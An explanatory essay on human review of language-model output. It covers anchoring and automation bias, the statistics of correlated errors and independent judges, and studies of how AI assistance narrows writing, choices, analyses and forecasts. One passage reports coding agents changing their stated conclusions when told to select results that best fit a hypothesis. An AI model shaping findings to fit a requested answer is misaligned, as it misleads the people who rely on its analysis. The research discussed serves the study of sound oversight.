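# Designing LLM Interfaces That Keep Human Judgement Independent and Limit the Spread of Model Errors

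## What changes when a person judges with a model's answer in view?

Human review of model output means that a person checks, corrects or approves a language model's answer before anyone acts on it. A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to write, summarise, translate and classify text. It builds its answers from patterns in its training data, and a wrong answer often reads as smoothly as a right one.

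In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) collected 113 papers from 2023 to 2025 in which an LLM supports a human decision. Medicine was the most common field, with 29 papers, and the tasks included diagnosis, treatment advice, fact-checking and data labelling. Much of the case for keeping a person in the process is legal and ethical. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond AI advice* that society can hold a human expert to account in a way it cannot hold an algorithm, and the European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight of high-stakes uses. These arguments assume that reviewers can still judge a case properly after seeing the model's answer, which experiments can test.

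### A complaint with a label already on it

In 2021, patients of seven public clinics in Singapore made 1,816 complaints. Koh, Wong and colleagues (2025) classified them in *Classifying Patient Complaints Using Artificial Intelligence–Powered Large Language Models*, using a standard scheme that gives each complaint a category and a severity, among other things. Two trained coders read each complaint separately, a third stepped in where they disagreed, and any remaining disagreements were settled by discussion. The researchers then ran three language models on the same complaints.

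One patient wrote that the doctor, when asked about test results, "was impatient and rushed through consultation". The human coders labelled this "Respect and patient rights". The models labelled it either "Institutional processes", which covers bureaucracy, waiting times and access to care, or "Listening", which covers staff who disregard what a patient tells them. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that each label had some merit. The choice still matters, because a clinic manager would look at the doctor's manners if the comment was labelled "Respect and patient rights", but at the length of appointment slots if it was labelled "Institutional processes".

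The Singapore coders worked without seeing the three models' labels. A reviewer might instead open the complaint and find "Institutional processes" already suggested as the category, with a button to accept it. The models' categories matched the coders' for 64% to 70% of complaints, so about one suggestion in three would have differed from the coders' choice. Stronger models have since replaced all three, so the figure shows only that such disagreements need not be rare.

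People call this kind of arrangement "human in the loop". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research by more than 100 experts, defines the term as an approach in which humans keep decision-making authority by reviewing and approving a system's actions before they take effect. In a complaints office, the phrase could cover several different jobs. The reviewer may approve the model's label with one click, edit it, or edit the one-sentence summary of the complaint that the model wrote along the way. They may also choose among three candidate categories, or break a tie when a colleague and the model have labelled the complaint separately and disagree.

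### What the label does to the reviewer

In the most common design, the advisor arrangement, the model makes a recommendation and one person sees it before making the final decision. Berger and colleagues attribute the weakness of this design to that order, because the outcome then depends on whether the person can tell good advice from bad. The reviewer with the impatient-doctor complaint therefore has to decide both which category fits the complaint and whether to trust the model in this case, and skill at the first does not guarantee skill at the second.

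Anchoring is the tendency of a person's judgement to shift towards the first answer they see. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974, and it isn't specific to computers, since a colleague's pencilled label would have the same effect. Suppose that a reviewer reading alone would have marked the complaint high on the severity scale of low, medium and high, but the model's label on the screen is low. The reviewer finds that too lenient and changes it to medium. An audit would count this as a correction, and so as evidence of working oversight, although the final mark is a step closer to the model's than it would otherwise have been. How often people override a model is therefore a poor measure of their independence.

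*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, a note on the website of the University of New Hampshire's computer science department, describes the same problem in a related task, correcting the scores a model has given to another system's output. It warns that people who see the model's score first usually agree with it, even when it is wrong, and that overwork and time pressure turn the check into rubber-stamping. The note relies on other researchers' experiments and reports no new ones.

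Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It is narrower than anchoring because it concerns only machines. Researchers first studied it in aviation and health care, long before language models. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes the older formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". That definition covers both commission errors, where a person follows wrong advice, and omission errors, where a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag.

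Suppose a patient complains of waiting fifty minutes at the clinic's pharmacy and going home with somebody else's tablets. The complaint belongs in the scheme's "Safety" category, which covers errors and incidents, but the suggested label is "Institutional processes", presumably because of the wait. A reviewer who reads about the tablets and accepts the label anyway makes a commission error. Now suppose the software also puts a red flag on complaints that senior staff should see at once, a use that Koh and colleagues recommend, but it doesn't flag this one. A reviewer who would have escalated the complaint unaided assumes from the missing flag that it isn't urgent, and doesn't escalate it. This is an omission error, and a reminder to double-check the label would not prevent it, because the screen shows no wrong statement about urgency for the reviewer to doubt.

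*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment with drug-safety alerts, found that participants acted on false alerts. They also missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the system failed to raise an alert than when they had no system.

Bengio and colleagues keep the distinction between the two forms and report growing evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is. They say people follow bad advice because they overlook signs of an error or believe the system is better than they are, and that a general preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts both.

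*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. The screen attributed the suggestions to an AI, but the researchers had prepared them by hand to control the mistakes. Some participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to enter a value rejected fewer suggestions and accepted more wrong ones. So did people with a favourable view of AI.

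This is decent evidence that a little extra work in an interface changes what people accept, but weaker evidence that it makes them do worse overall. The group with the extra work also wrongly changed fewer correct figures, so its overall accuracy was not lower. It was 68%, against 66% in the other group, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and time taken. The experiment is also hard to reconcile with another point in the Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which early encounters with a system strongly shape later behaviour, but Beck and colleagues opened with three right or three wrong suggestions and found no meaningful effect on the next seven.

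Automation bias is a tendency in a person, while overreliance and underreliance are outcomes. Overreliance is accepting a model's wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting its right ones. Beck and colleagues call these undercorrection and overcorrection. The reviewer who files the tablets under "Institutional processes" has overrelied. A colleague who caught that mistake last week and now overrules a string of correct labels out of suspicion is underrelying.

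Rejecting a model's correct answer may be just as common as accepting a wrong one, though most warnings concern the latter. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. When the AI system was right and the person had first been wrong, the person switched to the correct answer only 34% of the time. When the system was wrong and the person had been right, the person kept the correct answer 80% of the time. Given how often each situation arose, roughly 14 in every 100 cases ended in a wrong answer because someone rejected good advice, and fewer than 3 because someone gave up a correct answer. However, these people already had an answer of their own, which a reviewer who sees the label before reading the complaint may never form.

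### Two goals that can come apart

A designer may have either of two goals. One is to preserve decision diversity, the spread of judgements that different people reach on the same case. The loss of this diversity through the use of the same or similar models is called homogenisation. The other goal is to prevent error propagation, in which a model's mistake passes through human review into a decision, a record, a dataset or a later step of work. Independent judgement, which a person forms before or without seeing anyone else's answer, sometimes helps with both, but not always.

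If five reviewers in the tablets example see the complaint with the same wrong label and all accept it, their judgements become identical and the mistake enters the clinic's records, so both goals fail. The manager may not find out, because a common check on labelling quality is whether labellers agree, and here they agree perfectly. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement may overstate quality when everyone has seen the same suggestion. Five people working alone would also have made mistakes, but probably not all the same one, which is why a second reader is useful.

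If the five instead worked without the label, and carelessly at the end of a long week, one might skim and miss the part about the tablets, and another might misremember what the categories mean. Their labels would vary widely, but this diversity would come from mistakes and wouldn't be worth keeping. A correct suggestion would make their labels both more alike and more accurate. Although the New Hampshire note treats grading before seeing the machine's score as the safer practice, it similarly describes unsupported graders as highly variable, because they interpret the instructions differently or overlook relevant information.

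Those two sources of variation deserve different treatment. Overlooking the tablets is a mistake. Reading the instructions differently may also be a mistake, or it may reflect something real about the case, as with the impatient doctor, where a rushed appointment and a rude manner were both plausibly to blame. The clinic would learn from disagreement among reviewers that the complaint has two sides, and a uniform label would hide this. Diversity is therefore worth protecting to the extent that it carries information about the case. Chappidi and colleagues make a similar distinction for designers. Using a model to verify and narrow a decision suits tasks with a clear right answer, but many decisions have no such answer. They advise designers to decide early whether the model should broaden or narrow a person's view.

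### Where a designer can act

The designer of the complaints screen has five main points at which to intervene.

- What the reviewer sees. The screen can show a category, a category with reasons, or only the passages of the complaint that bear on the choice. Among the 17 roles for language models that Chappidi and colleagues identify, some deliver a verdict, one argues against a decision already made, and one sets out the relevant considerations while withholding any verdict.

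- When the reviewer sees it. In model-first order the suggestion comes before the person has recorded a judgement, and in human-first order it comes after. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier findings that people are faster and more confident with the suggestion first, and that a provisional decision of their own helps to reduce overreliance on wrong suggestions. A third possibility is to show the suggestion only on request. Steps of this kind, which make a person think before accepting an answer, are known as cognitive forcing.

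- Who sees it. Every reviewer might get the same suggestion, or only the second reader of each complaint, or only staff with enough experience to argue with it. Individual differences matter here, since in the experiment by Beck and colleagues the participants who were sceptical of AI were also the more accurate.

- What form the answer takes. This includes the number of options, any statement of confidence, the wording, and the effort that each response demands. If accepting takes one click and rejecting takes a typed explanation, the interface favours acceptance. Added effort can misfire in the other direction as well: Chappidi and colleagues cite work in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse, and they mention the "alert fatigue" of physicians.

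- How the judgements combine. In the advisor arrangement the reviewer's final label replaces the model's, and unless the software stores an earlier answer nobody can later tell what the reviewer thought unaided. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) examines a different rule. A person and a model judge separately, their shared answer stands if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't. The Singapore coders followed much the same procedure with people in every seat.

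## Why does it matter whether judges are independent?

A clinic that pays two people to read the same complaint relies on them not both making the same mistake. A numerical example shows how much the second reader helps.

### Three forecasts and a shared suggestion

Suppose three managers forecast that the clinics will receive 80, 110 and 125 complaints next month, and the true number is 100. The average of their forecasts, 105, is closer than any of the three. Statisticians usually square each error, which stops overestimates and underestimates from cancelling and makes large misses count for more. The managers' squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, or 375 on average, while the squared error of their average forecast is 25. The difference, 350, is the variance of the three forecasts, which is their average squared distance from 105.

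This is no coincidence. For any set of estimates:

*squared error of the average = average squared individual error − variance of the estimates*

In the example, 25 = 375 − 350. This holds because each person's error is the sum of two parts, the difference between their estimate and the group's average and the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring this sum and averaging over everyone eliminates the cross term, because differences from an average always add up to zero.

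Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, credit the result to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994). Since a variance is never negative, the squared error of the average prediction can't exceed the average squared error of the individual predictions. Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, illustrates this with seven experts' predictions of the 2005 American football draft. The experts' squared errors averaged 137.3. Subtracting the variance of their predictions, 102.9, gives the squared error of the combined prediction, 34.4, which was lower than any single expert's.

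Now suppose a model forecasts 120, and each manager moves their estimate halfway towards it. The last column of the table repeats the exercise with a more accurate model, which forecasts 102.

| | Working alone | Halfway to 120 | Halfway to 102 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 80, 110, 125 | 100, 115, 122.5 | 91, 106, 113.5 |
| Average estimate | 105 | 112.5 | 103.5 |
| Average squared individual error | 375 | 243.75 | 99.75 |
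| Variance of the estimates | 350 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Squared error of the average | 25 | 156.25 | 12.25 |

When the model's estimate is 120, the managers become more accurate individually but less accurate as a group. Their average squared individual error falls by about a third, but the squared error of their average rises more than sixfold. None of their three estimates is now below the true number, so nothing offsets the overestimates. When the model's estimate is 102, both errors fall.

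The variance drops to 87.5 in both cases, because moving everyone halfway to any common number halves the distances between them. The group therefore loses the same amount of diversity either way, and whether it gains or loses accuracy depends only on the model's forecast. For these three managers, any forecast between 85 and 105 would improve their average, but a much wider range, from about 61 to 129, would reduce the average squared individual error. An organisation that scores its staff one at a time could record an improvement while the averaged forecast it actually uses gets worse.

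### How many judges are there really?

Correlated errors are mistakes that several judges tend to make on the same cases. The usual measure is the correlation ρ, which is 0 when one judge's error doesn't help predict another's and 1 when their errors always rise and fall together.

In a set of lecture slides, Page splits the expected squared error of an average into a bias that all the judges share, a part that shrinks as judges are added, and a part due to correlation that hardly shrinks at all. If there is no shared bias, all the judges have the same error variance and every pair has the same correlation, then n judges are worth only this many independent ones:

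*effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

Five judges with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 5 / 1.8, or about 2.8, independent judges. At a correlation of 0.8, they are equivalent to 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) attributes this analysis to Clemen and Winkler (1985). Adding more judges doesn't help much, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. That limit is 5 in the first case and 1.25 in the second. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) notes that one more correlated expert usually adds surprisingly little information.

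A shared model can make people's errors correlated. For example, five people might make independent errors and consult a model that is exactly as accurate as each of them and whose errors are independent of theirs. If everyone moves halfway to the model's answer, each person's error variance halves. But the correlation between any two people's errors rises from 0 to 0.5, so the five are equivalent to only about 1.7 independent judges with that lower variance, and the error variance of their average rises by 50%.

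The larger the group, the more accurate a model must be to improve the group's average. If people move their estimates halfway toward the model's, one person deciding alone gains as long as the model's error variance is less than three times their own. The average of five people improves only if the model's error variance is less than 60% of one person's, and for thirty people the threshold is 10%. A tool can therefore help a single reviewer but harm a panel, and a trial on individual users would not reveal the harm.

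### Votes and common causes

Complaint categories can't be averaged, so an office that collects several labels for a complaint will usually go with the majority. In 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when this is a good idea. His jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the voters' chances of being right are statistically independent. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties).

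Suppose several reviewers are deciding whether a complaint needs urgent attention, and each is right 70% of the time. If they judge independently, a majority of five is right 84% of the time, and a majority of 25 is right 98% of the time. If they instead always follow the same model, which is right 80% of the time, each reviewer improves, but the majority is also right only 80% of the time, with five reviewers or 25. A model that is right 90% of the time would beat the five independent reviewers, but not the 25.

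Votes may not be independent even when the voters don't influence each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never meet may still have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot room, and that such common causes usually make their errors positively correlated. The same is true of five reviewers in separate offices who have all read the same suggested label and, to a lesser degree, of five reviewers without a model, since they share the patient's wording and the coding manual. Human judgements are rarely independent in Condorcet's sense, so the practical question is how much correlation the model adds.

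The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who are usually right may still be usually wrong on cases where the evidence is misleading, and that larger groups do worse on those cases. If a wrong label lowers each reviewer's chance of being right to 40%, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time, even if the reviewers otherwise judge independently. Because of such cases, the encyclopedia rejects the claim that very large groups are infallible but defends the weaker claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable.

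### Would different models help?

One apparent remedy is to give each reviewer a different model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different more than 350 models are from one another. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they picked the same wrong option.

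On one leaderboard, Stanford's Helm, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if each picked a wrong option at random. On the other, run by HuggingFace, pairs of the 349 models agreed on 42% of their shared errors, compared with about 13% by chance. Models agreed more often if they came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even after the analysis accounted for company and, where the data allowed, architecture and size. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

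The 60% is not a value of ρ for the formula above, and it is not evidence that models are uniquely alike.

Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people taking the same exam would also cluster on them. Today's models make fewer mistakes on such questions than the models in the study did, but the link between accuracy and correlated errors gives little reason to expect their remaining mistakes to be more varied.

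The same problem arises when a second model checks the first. Kim and colleagues graded models using another model's answers as the key. This overrated models that were less accurate than the one supplying the key, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct.

Mixing models can still help if one chooses them for how differently they err. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) had five models forecast 113 real events, such as whether a politician would announce a Senate run by a certain date. They then scored every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among the models. The best combination used four of the five models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly interchangeable in it, and leaving out either lowered the score by less than 0.1 points on a scale where a constant forecast of 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving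 out Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, although it ranked only third when working alone, because its forecasts were less correlated with the rest. The gains are small and come from a single tournament, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact figures. The result suggests that an office choosing a second model would benefit from comparing both models' mistakes on its own past cases, since a supplier's accuracy figures don't show how much those mistakes overlap.

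### When everyone uses the same algorithm

Correlation matters between organisations as well as within them. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) study what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They call this monoculture, a term from agriculture, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every farm grows the same crop. They show that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a comparable shock.

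In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own human evaluators or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Suppose the algorithm ranks candidate A first and C second, while one firm's own evaluators put B first. If that firm uses its evaluators' ranking and the other uses the algorithm, they hire A and B. If both use the algorithm, they hire A and C, and nobody checks whether C should rank above B.

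Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that two competing firms would each do best to adopt, whatever the other does, even though together they would hire better people if neither adopted it. The proof requires that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either ranking is on average better than the second candidate on that ranking. It also requires that the firm that picks second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. The result shows that this harm can happen, but not that it is common. A sufficiently accurate algorithm removes the harm, since two firms with the correct ranking would hire the two best people.

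*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) is more reassuring. It derives a limit on how much total welfare one kind of hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk overall in that market. It leaves open whether the same is true in other models of monoculture.

Kim and colleagues tested some of these ideas in simulated job markets, using real CVs and job descriptions and 20 language models as recruiters. They measured how well firms hired the applicants whom human raters had scored highest. Among the markets that used language models, firms did worst when they all used the same model and best when they used the latest model from each of five companies. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of a random selection of models, but their higher accuracy mattered more in these markets.

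Applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better when all the firms used one model, because a favoured applicant received several offers and could choose. But when 20 firms using a variety of models each interviewed their top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had chosen independently at random, about 0.3% would have been left out. Any sensible recruiter might have rejected some of the 20%, so the figure doesn't measure unfair exclusion.

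### Which disagreements are worth keeping?

The error identity doesn't show that more disagreement is always better. Page calls it a mathematical fact that diversity matters as much as individual ability, but *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) objects that diversity and individual error depend on the same estimates, so one normally can't raise the first without changing the second. If the third manager in the example had said 155 instead of 125, the variance would have risen from 350 to 950, but the average squared individual error would have risen from 375 to 1,175, and the squared error of the group's average from 25 to 225.

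The objection is right, and it matters for interface design because a designer can easily make people disagree more by giving them worse information. Page himself tells employers to look for relevant diversity. He suggests that a car company's engineers would be a good crowd for predicting which of two designs will last longer, because they understand different parts of the vehicle, but a poor one for predicting what customers will want.

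Disagreement over the impatient doctor carries information about the case, but labels that differ because a tired reviewer skimmed the complaint are noise. One way to tell them apart is to give a reviewer the same complaint again some weeks later. If the label changes, that part of the variation is noise. If two reviewers still disagree after relabelling, their difference is more likely to be meaningful, though it may only mean that one of them is harsher on doctors.

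Even informative disagreement helps only if a later step uses it. Someone has to average the estimates, count the votes or recheck the disputed cases, as the second person does in the hybrid confirmation tree. Disagreement caused by noise is different because, although averaging reduces its harm when the errors are independent, less noisy judges would be better still.

Grading and sentencing usually involve no averaging of judgements. A student gets one examiner's mark and a defendant one judge's sentence, so what matters to them is the individual error, which fell in the example even with the model at 120. If the three estimates were marks for the same essay, the gap between the harshest and the most generous examiner would also have halved, from 45 to 22.5. Treating like cases alike is a form of fairness and has value even when the common standard is slightly off. The drawback is that the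 marks now tend to err in the same direction, and a second examiner using the same model is less likely to notice the error on appeal.

*The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) is mostly concerned with the loss of diversity, but also accepts that too much diversity makes communication and coordination harder, and that some standardisation can help. A clearer coding manual would also make reviewers more consistent without relying on a model, although any mistake in the manual would be just as widely shared.

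Shared errors still matter when only one person reads each complaint, because someone may later count the labels. A manager who looks at monthly totals by category can tolerate a fair number of independent errors, because reviewers will miss some safety complaints and put some other complaints under "Safety" by mistake, and these errors partly offset each other. But if the model regularly files medication mix-ups under waiting times and the reviewers accept its labels, the safety total will be too low every month, however many reviewers the clinic employs.

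## Does assistance narrow the range of human judgements?

A shared model can make a group's errors more alike only if people move towards its answers. How far they move, and whether it matters, depends on what they are producing. Suppose ten clinic managers each write an apology to a patient, choose a training course for their receptionists and forecast next month's complaints. Ten similar apologies do little harm, since each patient reads only one. If all ten managers choose the same course, the clinics never find out whether another would have worked better. Only the forecasts have a right answer, so they are the only task where one can tell whether converging made the group more or less accurate.

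Researchers have studied how assistance affects the diversity of texts and ideas, of choices, and of judgements with a right answer. They measure diversity differently in each case, and a result for one need not hold for the others.

### Stories and metaphors

Discussions of this question usually start with *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), an experiment on fiction. Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. They randomly assigned the writers to three groups. One group worked alone, one could request a three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and one could request up to five. Of the writers with access to GPT-4, 88% requested at least one idea. The software stopped them from copying and pasting the ideas.

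To measure diversity, Doshi and Hauser turned each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's content, so that similar texts get similar lists. They calculated how close each story was to the average of the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one idea raised this similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These increases are 11% and 9% of the 8.1-point range of the unaided writers' scores. It's hard to say whether a reader would notice the difference, partly because that range depends on only the two most extreme stories. But because the study assigned writers to groups at random, the results are good evidence that access to the ideas caused the increases.

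GPT-4 generated a new idea for each request, so the writers did not all start from the same plot, but its ideas must still have had enough in common to make the stories more alike. Doshi and Hauser also found that writers with access to GPT-4's ideas produced stories about 4 points closer to an AI idea than unaided writers did. They describe this as anchoring, which may be right, but *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a 2026 review of creativity research, cautions that one person's fixation on a suggestion and a loss of diversity across many people's work occur at different levels. The evidence does not establish that a single mechanism causes both.

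A separate group of 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had received help. They gave stories from the one-idea group novelty ratings 5.4% higher than unaided stories, and those from the five-idea group ratings 8.1% higher. The aided stories therefore seemed more novel individually, even though they were more alike as a set. This is possible because readers compare a story with what they expect of stories in general, and each reader saw only six of the 293. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains by using the tool but the collection loses variety.

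Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, tested whether the loss depends on what the model contributes. They asked 644 people, about half of them native English speakers, for metaphors describing four experiences, including the most boring class they had ever taken. Each answer had the form "It feels like ... This is because ...". One group worked alone. The second started with five metaphors and explanations suggested by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. The third wrote their own metaphors, then saw five suggested explanations for each.

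The table gives the average similarity between each metaphor and the others that the same group wrote about the same experience. On this raw scale, a higher number means less diversity, and 1 would mean identical content.

| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Model supplies ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| Model refines explanations | 0.426 | 0.409 |

For native speakers, similarity rose by 0.036 when the model supplied ideas. When it only refined explanations, the estimated rise was 0.007, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Dong and Yakura conclude that people should generate the ideas and use the model to polish them. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2026) similarly argues that organisations can keep the productivity gains without losing creative diversity if they design the collaboration well.

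The metaphor experiment supports a narrower conclusion than it first appears to. Writers in the refinement group finished each metaphor before the model suggested anything about it, and the main measure left out the explanations. The model therefore had almost no opportunity to change the measured text. When Dong and Yakura included the explanations, similarity in the refinement group was 0.046 above the unaided level, compared with 0.028 in the group that received ideas, and the two groups did not differ reliably. The result for the metaphors alone is also imprecise, since the published p-value implies that the data are compatible with a rise of nearly 0.03.

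Refinement thus kept people's ideas distinct but made their explanations more alike. This may not matter much for a slogan, but it matters more for a complaints reviewer's explanation, because a colleague may later rely on it to decide whether the label was right. If five reviewers decide separately but give the same polished reasons, they will look more certain than they are.

Without help, the non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied than the native speakers'. When the model supplied ideas, this gap was no longer detectable. Dong and Yakura interpret this as losing the benefit of diverse contributors. However, their direct test of whether the gap had changed was not significant (p = 0.28), so the evidence for this loss is weaker than the evidence for the overall narrowing.

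A likely reason for the narrowing is that the models' own ideas are not very varied. Dong and Yakura had three models write metaphors in the role of each participant, using details such as age, education and first language. Every simulated set was less diverse than every human set, including the set from people who had received the model's ideas. Raising the models' randomness helped only up to a point. One model exceeded human diversity at the highest setting, but by then about one word in seven was gibberish.

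As with the stories, individual writers had a reason to accept the help. In total, 351 evaluators rated the metaphors from 0 to 100. Being given ideas raised native speakers' scores for novelty and surprise by an average of 4.8 points, with a larger gain for the weakest metaphors than for the best ones. Non-native speakers showed no detectable gain in novelty and surprise, but evaluators found their metaphors more fitting and better explained with help.

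### When an agent does the choosing

No choice of film is the right answer, but researchers can count what people pick from a fixed list. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) studied AI agents, which are models that act for a person instead of advising them. In their main experiment, 348 people each picked at least ten items from catalogues of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts. Two agents then picked the same number of items for each person. The generic agent knew nothing about the person, and the personalised agent had a 20-line summary based on that person's past conversations with ChatGPT.

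The generic agent chose items that were far more popular than those people chose for themselves. This lowered distinctiveness, which Matz and colleagues measure as the inverse of popularity, by 1.42 standard deviations. The personalised agent raised distinctiveness by 0.48 standard deviations, but the items it chose for any one person were more alike in content than the person's own choices, by 0.17 standard deviations. The generic agent's lists were slightly more varied than people's own.

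An earlier study in the same paper used the Facebook pages that 1,000 Americans followed. GPT-4o chose 50 times between two pages that a user already followed, and the researchers compared its choices with random picks from the same pairs. Both agents favoured popular pages, with standardised effects of 0.21 for the generic agent and 0.08 for the personalised one. Personalisation therefore made choices more distinctive in this study but slightly less distinctive in the other, so its effect is unsettled.

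Neither measure captures decision diversity as defined here. If personalised agents chose the same obscure documentary for everyone, distinctiveness would be high even though all the choices were identical. Variety within one person's list doesn't show how that list differs from other people's. The generic agent's result does concern differences between people, but it was almost inevitable, because an agent with the same catalogue and no information about users has no basis for choosing differently for each of them.

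A preliminary check by Matz and colleagues is more useful for human review than their main comparison. They randomly assigned people who made their own choices to see the film catalogue in a random order, an order chosen by ChatGPT, or an order that ChatGPT had personalised. The order made no significant difference to how distinctive or varied their choices were, apart from a small difference in distinctiveness between the random and personalised orders. The outcome therefore changed a great deal when a model made the decision but hardly at all when it only arranged the options. However, a list order is a weak form of advice, and people can easily browse 150 films. A single recommended answer beside an "accept" button could well have a larger effect.

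### One dataset, many analyses

Data analysis falls between a choice and a judgement with a right answer, since several methods may be defensible but the data still support some conclusions better than others. In an earlier project, 73 research teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. For *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the task 20 times each to two agents that write and run code, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They compared the results with those of 20 human teams drawn at random.

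They recorded 174 possible decisions for each analysis, such as which countries to include and which statistical method to use. They measured the overlap between two analyses as the number of decisions both made, divided by the number at least one of them made. The median overlap was about 0.45 between human analyses and between Claude Code's analyses, but 0.70 between Codex's. Codex's analyses were clearly narrower on this measure, although the paper's abstract describes Codex as matching human methodological diversity. That description is fair only for the number of analyses, since Codex ran 359 and the human teams 342.

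Claude Code is the better evidence that AI does not always narrow the range of methods. Its 1,058 analyses differed from one another about as much as the human ones did. However, the two agents' analyses overlapped more with each other (0.55) than with the human teams' (0.38 for Claude Code and 0.45 for Codex). An organisation that replaced half its analysts with one agent and half with the other would lose some approaches that people use, such as certain selections of countries.

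Varied methods also did not prevent the prompt from changing the conclusion. Under neutral instructions, 2 of Claude Code's 20 runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. When Alizadeh and colleagues told it to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, 18 of 20 did so, although its estimates barely changed. For Codex, the number rose from 3 to 5. Claude Code's verdicts split 18 to 2 both times, so a measure of their diversity would have been the same even though most runs rejected the hypothesis in the first set and endorsed it in the second.

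No human analyst worked with an agent in this study, so it shows how much the agents' own work varies but does not test how starting from that work affects a researcher.

### Forecasters with an assistant

Forecasts do have a right answer once the event has happened. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people to forecast six numbers, including a stock index, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea and the computing power of the Bitcoin network. They randomly gave each person one of three chatbots. The first used GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to follow the habits of successful forecasters. The second used the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events had happened before. The third, for the control group, used an older, weaker model with instructions not to forecast.

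Schoenegger and colleagues predicted that the assistants would make people's forecasts more alike and so make the group's combined forecast less accurate. They tested this by measuring the accuracy of each group's median forecast. The table shows average errors, standardised to make the questions comparable, and lower is better. The two right-hand columns leave out the Bitcoin question.

| | Individuals, all six | Median, all six | Individuals, five | Median, five |
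|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Careful assistant | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Biased assistant | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Across all six questions, both assistants improved individual forecasts by about a quarter, and the biased assistant's group had the best median. This odd result came from the question about the Bitcoin network's computing power, which many people seem to have confused with the price of a bitcoin, a vastly smaller number. The biased assistant's users entered much higher figures, which happened to be closer to the truth.

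Without that question, the biased assistant still made individuals more accurate than the control group, but it nearly doubled the error of the median estimate. The three managers whose model forecast 120 complaints show the same pattern. When asked directly, the biased assistant overestimated all six numbers, by between 13% and 471%. It may have kept some people from making wild guesses while pushing the whole group's estimates upwards. The careful assistant made both the individual estimates and the median more accurate.

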